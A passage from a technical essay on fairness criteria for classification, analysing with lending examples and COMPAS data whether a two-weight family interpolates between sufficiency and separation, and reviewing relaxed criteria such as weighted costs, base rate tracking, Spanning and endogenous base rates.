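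| (λ1, λ2) | TPR in Group 1 | FPR in Group 1 | Selection rate in Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.700 | 0.240 | 47.0% |
| (1, 1) | 0.816 | 0.444 | 63.0% |
| (1, 0) | 0.928 | 0.743 | 83.6% |

Raising λ1 from 0 to 1 and then lowering λ2 to 0 triples the false positive rate in Group 1. If we interpret the weights as costs, the lender now cares only about bad loans, yet it approves three quarters of the defaulters.

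Real costs determine how strict a rule should be. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan should approve applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%, in either group. The weights don't determine how strict the rule is. Predictive parity holds if 75% of approved applicants repay in both groups, and also if 95% do.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes costs and benefits in the definition by assigning a utility to each combination of decision and outcome, and asks which people should have equal average utility across groups. Comparing people who received the same decision gives sufficiency, whatever the exact utilities, as long as they are the same for both groups and differ between the two outcomes. In this approach, the choice between criteria depends on which people one compares, and changing a cost does not move a rule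 from sufficiency towards separation.

A weight can have a clearer meaning than λ1 and λ2 do. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes a criterion that allows a gap in false positive rates of up to λ times the gap in base rates. With λ = 0, no group may have a higher false positive rate than the rest. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the gap between Black and white defendants is 21 points in false positive rates and 12 points in base rates, so the criterion is met only if λ is at least 1.8. A judge could form a view on whether that is too lenient much more easily than on whether λ2 should be 0.5 or 0.6.

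### What condition (a) leaves uncontrolled

Condition (a) does not use true negatives. The earlier rule that gave Group 2 the same TPR and PPV as Group 1 satisfies condition (a) for every choice of weights, yet under it the lender approves 30% of defaulters in Group 1 and 13% in Group 2. In lending, a defaulter in Group 2 may have little reason to complain. If the rule assigned high-risk labels instead of loans, the same numbers would mean that innocent members of Group 1 were more than twice as likely to be labelled dangerous as those of Group 2.

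The condition also does not protect a group from having both a lower PPV and a lower TPR than another group. Weights of (1, 0) guarantee equal PPV and weights of (0, 1) guarantee equal TPR, but two positive weights guarantee neither. A rule can satisfy the condition while giving one group more false positives per true positive than another, as long as it also gives that group more false negatives per true positive. This is why Thorndike's rule allowed a lottery in Group 2.

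COMPAS is a real example. White defendants had a lower PPV than Black defendants (0.59 against 0.63) and also a lower TPR (0.52 against 0.72). ProPublica's counts give the following values for the ratio in condition (a) when λ1 = 1:

| λ2 | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.69 |
| 0.13 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.88 |

COMPAS fails predictive parity slightly, fails Thorndike's rule badly, and satisfies the compromise with weights (1, 0.13). If the label had been better for one group on PPV and better for the other on TPR, no positive weights would have satisfied the compromise. So choosing the weights afterwards can meet condition (a) exactly when the rule is less accurate for one group on both measures, which is the case that should worry an auditor most.

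Finally, condition (a) depends on which outcome the lender labels positive. If it had called default the positive outcome, the same formula would have produced condition (b). In the example with the shared ROC curve, this changes how many people in Group 2 get loans:

| (λ1, λ2) | Selection rate in Group 2 under (a) alone | Selection rate in Group 2 under (b) alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 21.3% | 2.4% |
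| (1, 1) | 28.2% | 25.8% |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | 37.8% |

The two columns agree in the bottom row because, on a shared curve, equal TPR implies equal FPR. In the top row they differ by a factor of nine. Condition (b) requires equal NPV there, and 28% of the people the lender refuses in Group 1 would have repaid, so the same must be true of those it refuses in Group 2. Only 30% of everyone in Group 2 would repay, so to reach 28% among those it refuses, the lender has to refuse almost the whole group. The applicants and loans are the same in both columns, which differ only in which outcome counts as positive. Requiring both conditions removes that choice, but on this curve no single threshold for Group 2 can meet both (a) and (b) in the first two rows.

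## Whether the two-weight family interpolates

On the shared ROC curve of the last example, no threshold for Group 2 met both conditions at (1, 0) or at (1, 1), though some other kind of rule might. If no rule can satisfy the members between sufficiency, at weights (1, 0), and separation, at (0, 1), the family includes both criteria but offers no compromise between them. Hutchinson and Mitchell cite Petersen and Novick's result for (1, 1) but do not otherwise say which members a rule can satisfy. The answer follows algebraically from their definition.

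### Two equations in two unknowns

Keep Group 1's rule as it is, with 400 true positives, 100 false negatives, 150 false positives and 350 true negatives. For any pair of weights, the two ratios in the definition are then just numbers. Call them A and B (A no longer stands for the group):

A = (400 + 150·λ1) / (400 + 100·λ2)

B = (350 + 100·λ1) / (350 + 150·λ2)

Group 2 satisfies the member if its own two ratios equal A and B. Its base rate is given, so only two things about its confusion matrix are unknown, its TPR, t, and its FPR, f. Let o = (1 − p)/p be the number of defaulters per repayer in Group 2, here 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. For each repayer, the group then has t true positives, 1 − t false negatives, o·f false positives and o·(1 − f) true negatives, and condition (a) becomes

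(t + λ1·o·f) / (t + λ2·(1 − t)) = A

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

[1 − A(1 − λ2)]·t + λ1·o·f = A·λ2

The same steps for condition (b), with a final division by o, give

(λ1/o)·t + [1 − B(1 − λ2)]·f = 1 − B + λ1/o

Both equations are linear in t and f. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) similarly writes common fairness criteria as equations in the cells of both groups' confusion matrices, and calls a set of criteria incompatible if its equations have no solution. Equal TPR is linear in these cells, but equal PPV is quadratic because it multiplies cells from one group by cells from the other. Fixing Group 1's matrix makes equal PPV linear, since one factor in each product is then a constant.

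Their formula for a rule with given predictive values also checks the sufficiency end. The share of the group that are true positives is PPV × (p − (1 − NPV))/(PPV + NPV − 1), which for Group 2 is 0.727 × 0.078/0.505 = 0.112. This matches the 112 true positives per 1,000 people found earlier. The two equations above give the same result at (1, 0), where t = 112/300 = 0.373.

### Along the straight path

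The simplest way to get from sufficiency to separation is to use weights (1 − w, w) and raise w from 0 to 1. Solving the two equations at each value of w gives the rule Group 2 needs. For comparison, Group 1 has a TPR of 0.800, an FPR of 0.300, a PPV of 0.727 and an NPV of 0.778.

| w | TPR in Group 2 (t) | FPR in Group 2 (f) | PPV | NPV | Approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sufficiency) | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.727 | 0.778 | 154 |
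| 0.25 | 0.623 | 0.138 | 0.659 | 0.842 | 284 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.129 | 0.727 | 0.910 | 330 |
| 0.45 | 0.992 | 0.068 | 0.862 | 0.996 | 345 |
| 0.5 | no solution | no solution | – | – | – |
| 0.55 | 0.344 | 0.362 | 0.290 | 0.694 | 357 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.432 | 0.778 | 370 |
| 0.75 | 0.686 | 0.280 | 0.512 | 0.842 | 401 |
| 1 (separation) | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.891 | 450 |

The first step, to w = 0.25, looks like a real compromise. The gap in TPR between the groups falls from 43 points under sufficiency to 18, and the gaps in PPV and NPV are only 7 and 6 points. By w = 0.45, however, the lender has to approve 99% of the repayers in Group 2 and only 7% of the defaulters, which is close to perfect prediction. From about w = 0.451 the solution has a TPR above 1, so no rule exists until about w = 0.525, where the required rule is absurd in the opposite direction.

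The number of approvals barely changes across the gap, but the lender goes from approving all 300 repayers in Group 2 and 46 defaulters just before it to approving no repayers and about 345 defaulters just after it. Up to about w = 0.55, the rule is still worse than a lottery because it approves a larger share of defaulters than of repayers.

The separation end is not much better. A lender that moves from w = 1 to w = 0.75 lowers Group 2's PPV from 0.533 to 0.512, further from the 0.727 that sufficiency would need. At w = 0.6 it approves the same 210 defaulters as under separation but 80 fewer repayers.

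The row for w = 0.4 is the earlier rule that gave Group 2 the same TPR and PPV as Group 1, and the row for w = 0.6 is the one that gave it the same FPR and NPV. The rule with equal TPR and PPV satisfies condition (a) for every choice of weights, but it satisfies condition (b) only when Group 1's ratio in that condition is 1, meaning λ1·FN = λ2·FP. Group 1 has 100 false negatives and 150 false positives, so λ1 must be 1.5 times λ2, which happens on this path at w = 0.4. The same reasoning with the roles of the errors reversed gives w = 0.6.

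### Why the path breaks

Each equation is a straight line on a plot with FPR across and TPR up, and the rule for Group 2 is the point where the two lines cross. At w = 0 both lines rise, line (a) steeply and line (b) gently. At w = 1 line (a) is horizontal, at a TPR of 0.80, and line (b) is vertical, at an FPR of 0.30. As w increases, line (a) turns anticlockwise through the vertical, while line (b) turns clockwise through the horizontal. Lines that turn this far in opposite directions have to be parallel somewhere on the way. Here it happens at w = 0.5:

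(a) t = 1.118 − 2.47·f

(b) t = 1.275 − 2.47·f

No pair of rates can satisfy both. When w is near 0.5, the lines are nearly parallel, so they cross far outside the 0 to 1 range of possible rates.

The algebraic version of this uses the determinant of the two equations, a number that is zero exactly when the lines are parallel (or are the same line):

[1 − A(1 − λ2)]·[1 − B(1 − λ2)] − λ1²

The o in the first equation cancels the 1/o in the second, so the determinant does not depend on Group 2 at all. At sufficiency, A is 1/PPV and B is 1/NPV, and the determinant simplifies to

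(1 − PPV − NPV) / (PPV × NPV)

At sufficiency, the determinant is negative for any informative rule, meaning one where the people it approves are more likely to repay than the people it refuses (PPV > 1 − NPV). For Group 1 it is −0.89. At separation, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 = 1 for every rule. It changes continuously with the weights as long as Group 1 has some true positives and some true negatives, so every continuous path of non-negative weights from sufficiency to separation, straight or curved, passes through a point where it is zero.

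A zero determinant would be harmless if the two lines coincided there. To see when they do, let x and y be the shares of a group that are true positives and false positives, so that x = p·t and y = (1 − p)·f. Multiplying the first equation by p and the second by 1 − p gives

[1 − A(1 − λ2)]·x + λ1·y = A·λ2·p

λ1·x + [1 − B(1 − λ2)]·y = (1 − B)(1 − p) + λ1·p

The base rate p now appears only on the right. If λ1 is positive and the determinant is zero, the left side of the first equation is a constant k times the left side of the second, so a solution exists only if the first right side is also k times the second. This holds at Group 1's base rate, because Group 1's own matrix solves the equations. Both right sides are straight-line functions of p, so if it also holds at one other base rate, it holds for every p, including 0 and 1.

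- At p = 0 the right sides are 0 and 1 − B, so B = 1.
- With B = 1, the second bracket equals λ2. Comparing the coefficients of y gives λ1 = k·λ2, and comparing those of x gives 1 − A(1 − λ2) = k·λ1.
- At p = 1 the right sides are A·λ2 and λ1, so A·λ2 = k·λ1. Combined with the previous line, this gives 1 − A(1 − λ2) = A·λ2, so A = 1.

Substituting A = 1 gives λ1 = λ2. If the weights are equal and positive, A = 1 means that Group 1 has as many false positives as false negatives. Group 2's ratios must also be 1, so the same holds there. Each group's selection rate therefore equals its base rate, which is the strict form of Thorndike's proportional selection. A rule that makes no errors is a special case.

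If λ1 is zero, the determinant is zero only when λ2 is also zero, at the empty member (0, 0). A path can go through that point, from (1, 0) to (0, 0) to (0, 1). But (λ1, 0) is just sufficiency for every positive λ1, and (0, λ2) is just separation for every positive λ2. On this path the lender therefore satisfies sufficiency in full before (0, 0), neither criterion at that point, and separation in full after it.

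Petersen and Novick's result for (1, 1) is one case of this. Because 1 − λ2 is zero there, the determinant is 1 − 1 = 0 for every possible Group 1, and only proportional selection is left. If Group 1's rule is informative, each positive λ2 has exactly one positive λ1 that makes the determinant zero, so the weights with this problem form a single curve through (0, 0) and (1, 1). When Group 1's base rate is exactly 0.5, as it is here, the curve is the diagonal λ1 = λ2. No rule for Group 2 can then satisfy any member with equal positive weights, because Group 1 has unequal numbers of false positives (150) and false negatives (100).

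The break also appears in real data. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the determinant is zero at w = 0.499 if the rule for Black defendants stays fixed and at w = 0.497 if the rule for white defendants does. Group 2's base rate affects how much of the path is lost but not where the break is. With a base rate of 0.45 instead of 0.3, the stretch without any rule would shrink from 0.451–0.525 to about 0.487–0.504.

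### The one unbroken route

Now let Group 1's lender approve 500 people instead of 550, with 125 false positives and 125 false negatives. The determinant is still zero at w = 0.5, but the lines coincide there, and the path has no gap:

| w | TPR in Group 2 | FPR in Group 2 | PPV | NPV | Approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.467 | 0.129 | 0.608 | 0.792 | 230 |
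| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.179 | 0.583 | 0.821 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 0.669 | 0.215 | 0.571 | 0.847 | 352 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.875 | 400 |

Every rate moves steadily from its value under sufficiency to its value under separation, as it should in an interpolation, though most of the fall in PPV happens in the first quarter of the path. At exactly w = 0.5, both conditions require only that 300 people in Group 2 be approved, so a lottery for 300 loans would satisfy them too. The middle row therefore gives the rates that the neighbouring solutions approach from both sides.

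The smooth path exists only because Group 1's two kinds of error are exactly equal in number. Any difference between them reopens a gap around w = 0.5.

The test so far has held Group 1's rule fixed, as a lender might if it considered that rule settled. A lender that adjusts both rules as the weights change may be able to satisfy members that are impossible with the original Group 1 rule. But the determinant depends continuously on Group 1's matrix as well as on the weights, and it still starts negative and ends positive, so it must pass through zero, where the proof above applies. Any continuous path from sufficiency to separation therefore goes through equal weights and proportional selection in both groups, unless Group 1's rule is perfect at that point or the path uses the empty member. In the example, a lender with money for fewer than 800 loans cannot take that path.

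### What a lender can still use

Away from the break, each member of the two-weight family still has exactly one solution for Group 2, and for many weights that solution is a possible confusion matrix. Each member is a pair of equalities, so this fits the result that any two of seven common criteria can hold together, which Defrance and De Bie also proved in *Maximal Fairness* (2023).

Even when a confusion matrix is possible, the lender's information may not allow it. Suppose the scores for both groups have the ROC curve TPR = FPR^0.185, which passes through Group 1's point (0.30, 0.80). If Group 1 keeps its original rule, the rate pair required for Group 2 lies on or below this curve for w up to about 0.33. From there until the gap, it lies above the curve, so the score is not accurate enough to achieve it. Above about w = 0.55, it lies below the curve again.

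The lender can reach a point below the curve, but only by using its score less well than it could. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows how to construct such rules for calibrated scores with finitely many values. Any attainable pair of predictive values comes from mixing a threshold with a lottery that has the same selection rate. To satisfy sufficiency in the example, the lender has to approve 154 people in Group 2. A threshold alone would choose 142 repayers among them, a PPV of 0.92. To lower this to Group 1's 0.727, the lender would apply the threshold to 69% of Group 2 applicants and draw lots for the rest.

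In the example, one member of the family requires neither a lottery nor a better score. At w ≈ 0.33, which gives weights of about (0.67, 0.33), the required point is on the curve, with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.14. Group 2's PPV is then 0.68 and its NPV 0.87. The groups differ by 10 points in TPR, 16 in FPR, 5 in PPV and 9 in NPV, which seems a reasonable compromise. But the curve determines which member this is, and a lender that wanted a different balance could not get it by changing w without also making its decisions worse.

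The simplest repair is to drop one condition, as Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest. A line of possible rules satisfies the remaining equation, and the ROC curve determines which of them is a threshold rule. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), where no rule meets both conditions, condition (a) alone leads the lender to approve 214 repayers and 114 defaulters in Group 2, while condition (b) alone leads it to approve 225 and 149. Both rules are sensible and fairly close to each other, which suggests that the trouble at equal weights comes more from requiring two exact equalities than from the idea of a middle position.

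That makes tolerances look attractive. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, study criteria that are ratios of linear expressions in TPR and FPR, a form that conditions (a) and (b) both have. They choose a target value for the ratio and let each group deviate slightly from it, which turns each line into a strip. Strips around two parallel lines overlap if they are wide enough. In the example at (0.5, 0.5), Group 1's ratios are 1.056 and 0.941. If the lender approves 218 repayers and 126 defaulters in Group 2, which is possible with a threshold on the shared curve, Group 2's ratios are 1.085 and 0.965. A tolerance of 0.035 is then enough, and the groups' TPR, FPR, PPV and NPV each differ by between 7 and 12 points.

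The same tolerance also allows some rules that are worse than a lottery. For example, if the lender approved 96 repayers and 238 defaulters, Group 2's ratios would be 1.086 and 0.971, almost the same as before. Near the break, good and bad rules have nearly the same ratios, so the lender needs another criterion for choosing between them. Jiang and Dobriban choose the rule with the smallest loss, such as the fewest errors, among those within tolerance. On the COMPAS data and on US census income data, their method met approximate versions of equal selection rates, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time, with nearly the smallest loss of accuracy those constraints allow.

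In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of rates on a fine grid that equalize FPR, the false negative rate and PPV across groups, exactly or within a tolerance. With no tolerance, such combinations existed only for groups with equal base rates. Allowing differences of up to 10 percentage points raised the total from 3,640 to 199,314. With a 5-point tolerance, there were still many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, mostly for base rates near one half.

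The results of their tests on real data depend on the base rates in the same way. For a Ukrainian-language exam in which 4% of women and 11% of men had the outcome, they found no number of people to select that met all three conditions. For a diabetes data set with base rates of 90% and 45%, selecting between 5% and 10% of the people met all three. Because these tests select people whose outcomes are already known, they show that a suitable selection exists, but not that a lender could find it in advance. Jiang and Dobriban make the same objection.

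Tolerances can also be applied directly to separation and sufficiency, without the two weights. Benger and Ligett did this in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* by measuring a rule's distance from each criterion.

An existing rule can also fall outside the family. COMPAS satisfied condition (a) with weights (1, 0.13), but condition (b) would need (1, 0.20). For every λ1, the λ2 that satisfies (b) is larger than the one that satisfies (a), so no pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions for COMPAS.

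## Weaker criteria that try to remove the conflict

A designer can also keep one criterion in full and weaken the other. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) kept calibration within groups and replaced the two equalities of separation with one.

### One weighted cost

Pleiss and colleagues use error rates that apply to scores as well as to decisions. The false positive rate becomes the average score of actual negatives, and the false negative rate becomes the average of 1 minus the score among actual positives. Each group then has a cost:

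cost = a × FPR + b × FNR

The designer chooses nonnegative values for a and b, at least one of which must be positive. The relaxed criterion requires calibrated scores and the same cost in every group.

Suppose every loan applicant has a calibrated score of 0.9 or 0.1. In Group 1, where the base rate is 0.5, 500 people score 0.9 and 500 score 0.1. In Group 2, where the base rate is 0.3, 250 people score 0.9 and 750 score 0.1. If the lender counts only the error of giving repayers low scores (a = 0, b = 1), the cost is 0.18 in Group 1 and 0.30 in Group 2.

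Without better information the lender cannot improve Group 2's scores, so it has to make Group 1's worse, and it can do this without losing calibration. It picks some people in Group 1 at random and gives them all a score of 0.5, the group's base rate. Half of the people picked would repay, so the new score is accurate for them as a set. Their cost is 0.5, so the share α who must lose their real score is

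α = (0.30 − 0.18) / (0.50 − 0.18) = 0.375

Other weights lead the lender to withhold information from other people.

| Cost equalized | Who loses their score | FNR, Group 1 and Group 2 | FPR, Group 1 and Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0.18, 0.30 | 0.18, 0.13 |
| FNR (a = 0, b = 1) | 37.5% of Group 1 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| FPR (a = 1, b = 0) | 30% of Group 2 | 0.18, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.18 |
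| FPR + FNR (a = 1, b = 1) | 10.7% of Group 1 | 0.21, 0.30 | 0.21, 0.13 |

When base rates differ, equalizing one error rate always widens the gap in the other, because the FNR of a calibrated score is (1 − p)/p times its FPR in a group with base rate p. This ratio is 1 in Group 1 and 2.33 in Group 2, so the groups can have the same FPR and the same FNR only if both rates are zero. Pleiss and colleagues prove more generally that equalizing two different costs requires perfect prediction.

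Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It achieves equality by making one group's scores worse, which helps nobody, and it randomly chooses who loses out. In the second row of the table, a lender that approves scores above 0.6 would refuse about 188 people in Group 1 whose real score is 0.9, and about 169 of them would have repaid. Another method might spread the burden more evenly within the group, but they show that no calibrated method has a lower cost.

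The experiments on real data in "On Fairness and Calibration" gave mostly discouraging results. Equalizing the FNR of income predictions for women and men widened the gap in FPR. For COMPAS, the FPR could not be equalized at all. Black defendants who did not reoffend had such high average scores that matching them would have required scores for white defendants less accurate than giving every white defendant the group's base rate. The one easy case was a data set on heart conditions, with a missed condition counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted error rates for middle-aged adults and seniors were already close, so few predictions had to change. The paper concludes that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to relax both.

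Unlike λ1 and λ2, the weights a and b set how much each kind of error counts as a harm. They multiply the two error rates, which are then added, so a = 2b means that a point of FPR counts as much as two points of FNR. The two-weight family instead puts the errors on opposite sides of a fraction, where more of one kind can cancel out more of the other. If an auditor picks the weights afterwards and uses the same ones for both groups, positive a and b can equalize the weighted costs only when each group is worse off on one error rate. A rule with higher error rates of both kinds in one group therefore fails the weighted-cost criterion, whereas a rule with both a lower PPV and a lower TPR in one group can still satisfy condition (a), as COMPAS did.

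Equal costs are not necessarily low. Raising a does not make the lender more careful about defaulters, and in the example the lender makes the costs equal only by adding errors.

### Base rate tracking

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva weakened the other side of the conflict by proposing base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the average scores could be 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.6 and 0.4. The idea, as Eva explains in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), is that an algorithm may treat groups differently only in proportion to a relevant difference between them. Too small a gap in scores is therefore also unfair. If women reoffend much less often than men before trial, predicting similar rates for both would be unfair to women.

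As Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the objection that everyone belongs to many groups applies here as well as to calibration. Scores can track the base rates of men and women without tracking those of homeowners and renters.

Eva also allows a ratio variant, in which the average score divided by the base rate is the same in every group. Eva does not choose between this variant and the original form. For a yes-or-no decision, the average score is the selection rate, so the ratio variant is Thorndike's rule and the original form is the constant-difference repair of that rule.

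Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration. A calibrated score has an average equal to the base rate in every group, so it tracks base rates. But a score can track base rates without being calibrated. Suppose one group has a base rate of 2/3 and everyone in it scores 5/6, while the other has a base rate of 1/3 and everyone scores 1/2. Both averages are 1/6 too high, so they differ by the same amount as the base rates, and base rate tracking holds even though the score is not calibrated in either group.

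Weakening calibration this far does not remove the conflict. Write f⁺ and f⁻ for the false positive and false negative rates of a score, as Pleiss and colleagues define them. Equalized odds here means that both are the same in every group. A group's average score is then

average score = (1 − p)·f⁺ + p·(1 − f⁻)

Subtracting p from both sides gives

average score − p = f⁺ − p·(f⁺ + f⁻)

Base rate tracking requires the left side to be the same in two groups, and equalized odds makes f⁺ and f⁻ the same. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

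0 = (p₁ − p₂)(f⁺ + f⁻)

Either the base rates are equal or both error rates are zero. The lender that gave both groups an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.2 approved 5 percentage points more than the base rate in Group 1 (55% against 50%) and 15 points more in Group 2 (45% against 30%). The 10-point difference between these excesses is the size of the conflict, and it equals the gap in base rates (0.2) times the sum of the error rates (0.5).

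Stewart and colleagues state the same result for the ratio variant, without giving the proof, but there it has an exception. Dividing the average score by p gives

average score / p = f⁺·(1 − p)/p + 1 − f⁻

If f⁺ is zero, the base rate drops out and f⁻ can take any value. For example, the earlier rule approved 40% of repayers in each group and no defaulters. Its selection rate is 0.4 times the base rate in both groups, so it satisfies both Thorndike's rule and separation even though the base rates differ. This exception has little practical use because it requires a lender that never approves a defaulter.

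The same kind of score gives a reason to prefer the original form. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, compares criteria by which scores satisfy them under every possible division of the population into groups. Only a perfect score satisfies the original form under every division. The ratio form also allows a score that gives 0 to every defaulter and 0.4 to every repayer, which underestimates all the repayers.

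Calibration implies base rate tracking for scores but not for decisions. As the lending example showed, sufficiency requires the gap in selection rates to be wider than the gap in base rates, and separation requires it to be narrower. Base rate tracking requires the two gaps to be equal, so it lies between the two criteria and conflicts with both.

In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Crespo, Rando and colleagues used four measures of how far ethnic groups' average COMPAS scores depart from their actual reoffending rates. They found significant deviations on all four and concluded that anyone who accepts base rate tracking has good reason to worry about racial bias in COMPAS, even though it satisfies predictive parity and a weak form of calibration.

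ProPublica's counts show a similar departure in the labels. The gap between Black and white defendants is 24 percentage points in the rate of higher-risk labels but 12 in the rearrest rate. If the surplus recidivists that Barenstein identified are spread evenly over races and labels, removing them leaves gaps of 24 and 11 points, so the departure is about the same.

### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration differently, to a criterion called Spanning that can hold alongside equalized odds. Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25% of a group reoffend and everyone in it scores above 0.25, the score fails because it overestimates the group's overall risk. Calibration implies Spanning because a group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, and an average cannot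 lie outside the range of the scores.

Their simplest example has two groups of three people. One person in the first group has the outcome and two people in the second do. Everyone with the outcome scores 2/3 and everyone without it scores 1/3. The base rates, 1/3 and 2/3, are at the ends of the range of scores, so Spanning holds. In both groups, the average error is 1/3 for people with the outcome and 1/3 for people without it, so equalized odds holds. The stronger version, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in both groups, also holds.

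This example is limited because a cut-off at 0.5 would classify all six people correctly. A second example avoids the problem by using a yes-or-no rule that misses half of the actual positives in each group. But Spanning is a weak requirement for yes-or-no rules. Their scores are 0 and 1, and every base rate lies between 0 and 1, so a lender satisfies Spanning whenever it approves at least one applicant and refuses at least one in each group. The rule that gave Group 2 the same error rates as Group 1 therefore satisfies Spanning, no matter how much its predictive values differ between the groups.

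So Spanning gives up sufficiency's main guarantee, that a score or decision carries the same evidence about the outcome in every group. It also does not control the average score. In a group with a base rate of 0.25, a score of 0.3 for everybody fails, while a score of 0.2 for one person and 0.9 for the rest passes. Nielsen and Stewart reply to such cases that they propose Spanning as a necessary condition of fairness, alongside others, and not as a sufficient one.

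They also consider whether a company could game the criterion by giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They answer that assigning extreme scores haphazardly would tend to violate equalized odds, and that nobody can guarantee both criteria without knowing the outcomes in advance. This is true of exact equality but less reassuring in practice. Suppose a lender scores everyone 0.9 and then changes one person's score in each group of 1,000 to 0. Spanning now holds, but the scores are still useless, and the average scores of repayers and defaulters shift by at most 0.003, which no auditor would notice.

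Spanning still sets a demanding ideal because, like calibration and base rate tracking, it holds for every possible grouping only if the score is perfect. Sufficiency for scores lacks this property, because giving everyone a different score satisfies it for every grouping, however wrong the scores are.

### Calibrated scores and balanced decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the theorems by requiring calibration within groups only of the score, and equal error rates only of the decisions made by applying a single cut-off to it. The theorems rule out a score or a decision rule that has both properties, but not this combination.

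A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with cut-off c if, in each group, the PPV is at least c and the share of refused people who would have repaid is below c. The construction is simple. Everyone approved in a group gets that group's PPV as their score, and everyone refused gets the share of refused people who would have repaid. For the lender with equal error rates, the scores are:

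| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.727 | 0.533 |
| Refused | 0.222 | 0.109 |

These scores are calibrated in both groups. A lender who sees only the scores, and not group membership, will reproduce the decisions by approving everyone who scores above 0.5, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 in each group.

Whether this works depends on the cut-off. At 0.6, the same lender would refuse everyone in Group 2. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan needs a cut-off of 0.8. The PPV in Group 2 must then reach 0.8, so equal error rates are possible only if the TPR is at least 9.3 times the FPR. More informative data make such a ratio easier to achieve, which is why Reich and Vijaykumar warn against deleting sensitive features in the name of fairness.

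They tested this advice on a US household survey, predicting whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They compared people with and without education beyond secondary school, and aimed for equal TPR at a cut-off of about 0.9.

| Method | TPR, more and less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate score | 0.795, 0.661 | 0.517 |
| All features, calibrated with equal TPR | 0.727, 0.727 | 0.532 |
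| Sensitive features removed | 0.603, 0.518 | 0.591 |

Removing the sensitive features was worse for both groups and for the lender. Requiring calibration on top of equal TPR cost the lender nothing extra. On the COMPAS scores from Broward County, the method removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

The new score hides differences between weak and strong applicants by merging them. Suppose the lender's best estimates have the ROC curve that passes through a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 in both groups. The weakest applicant approved in Group 2 then has only about a 17% chance of repaying but a score of 0.533. Like the method of Pleiss and colleagues, this one works because a score can discard information and stay calibrated. A lender that could see the original estimates would want to make different decisions.

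Sufficiency also continues to fail for decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates leave the predictive values unequal, so an approval remains weaker evidence of repayment in Group 2. Their split suits someone who, like Hedden, thinks calibration matters for scores and not for decisions, but it is less useful to a judge who sees only the words "high risk".

### Changing the base rates

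All of these proposals take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them change. In their model each person chooses whether to comply with some requirement, such as reporting income honestly, knowing that an imperfect algorithm will then judge them. A favourable decision, such as not being audited, is worth r to the person, and Penn and Patty call r the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if their private cost of doing so is at most

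r × (TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are below this level. An institution can therefore equalize TPR and FPR by adding some randomness to the decisions, then set r separately for each group so that the same share complies in both. With equal base rates and equal error rates, both separation and sufficiency hold.

Penn and Patty give three examples with normally distributed costs. The table assumes that TPR − FPR is 0.5.

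| Costs in group X and group Y (mean, standard deviation) | Compliance with no stakes | Stakes that equalize compliance | Compliance in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0, 1; Y: 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | 0 for X, 2 for Y | 50% |
| X: 0, 2; Y: 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | 4 for both | 84% |
| X: 0, 2; Y: −1, 1 | 50%, 84% | −4 for both | 16% |

In the first row, complying is harder for group Y throughout, so the gap closes only if the same favourable decision is worth more to a member of Y than to a member of X. In the second row, the groups' costs overlap so that strong, equal incentives bring both groups to 84% compliance. In the third, equal stakes work only if they are negative, which means rewarding people for not complying. Penn and Patty prove that there is always a pair of stakes that closes the gap without discouraging compliance, but that the two stakes must differ whenever one group's costs are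 higher throughout.

Penn and Patty note that unequal stakes already exist, as in means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. Setting stakes by race or sex would be much harder to defend, and Penn and Patty leave open whether it is ever the right remedy.

The model also requires that people know the rule before they act and respond to it, and that the institution can set the stakes for each group and knows roughly how burdensome compliance is. Penn and Patty exclude past criminal records and medical diagnoses, which no incentive can change. Loans and bail also fit poorly, because repayment and reoffending happen after the decision, when the prospect of a favourable decision can no longer motivate anyone. The original theorems still apply to a lender whose current applicants have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 in the two groups.

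## Measuring and trading the distance from each criterion

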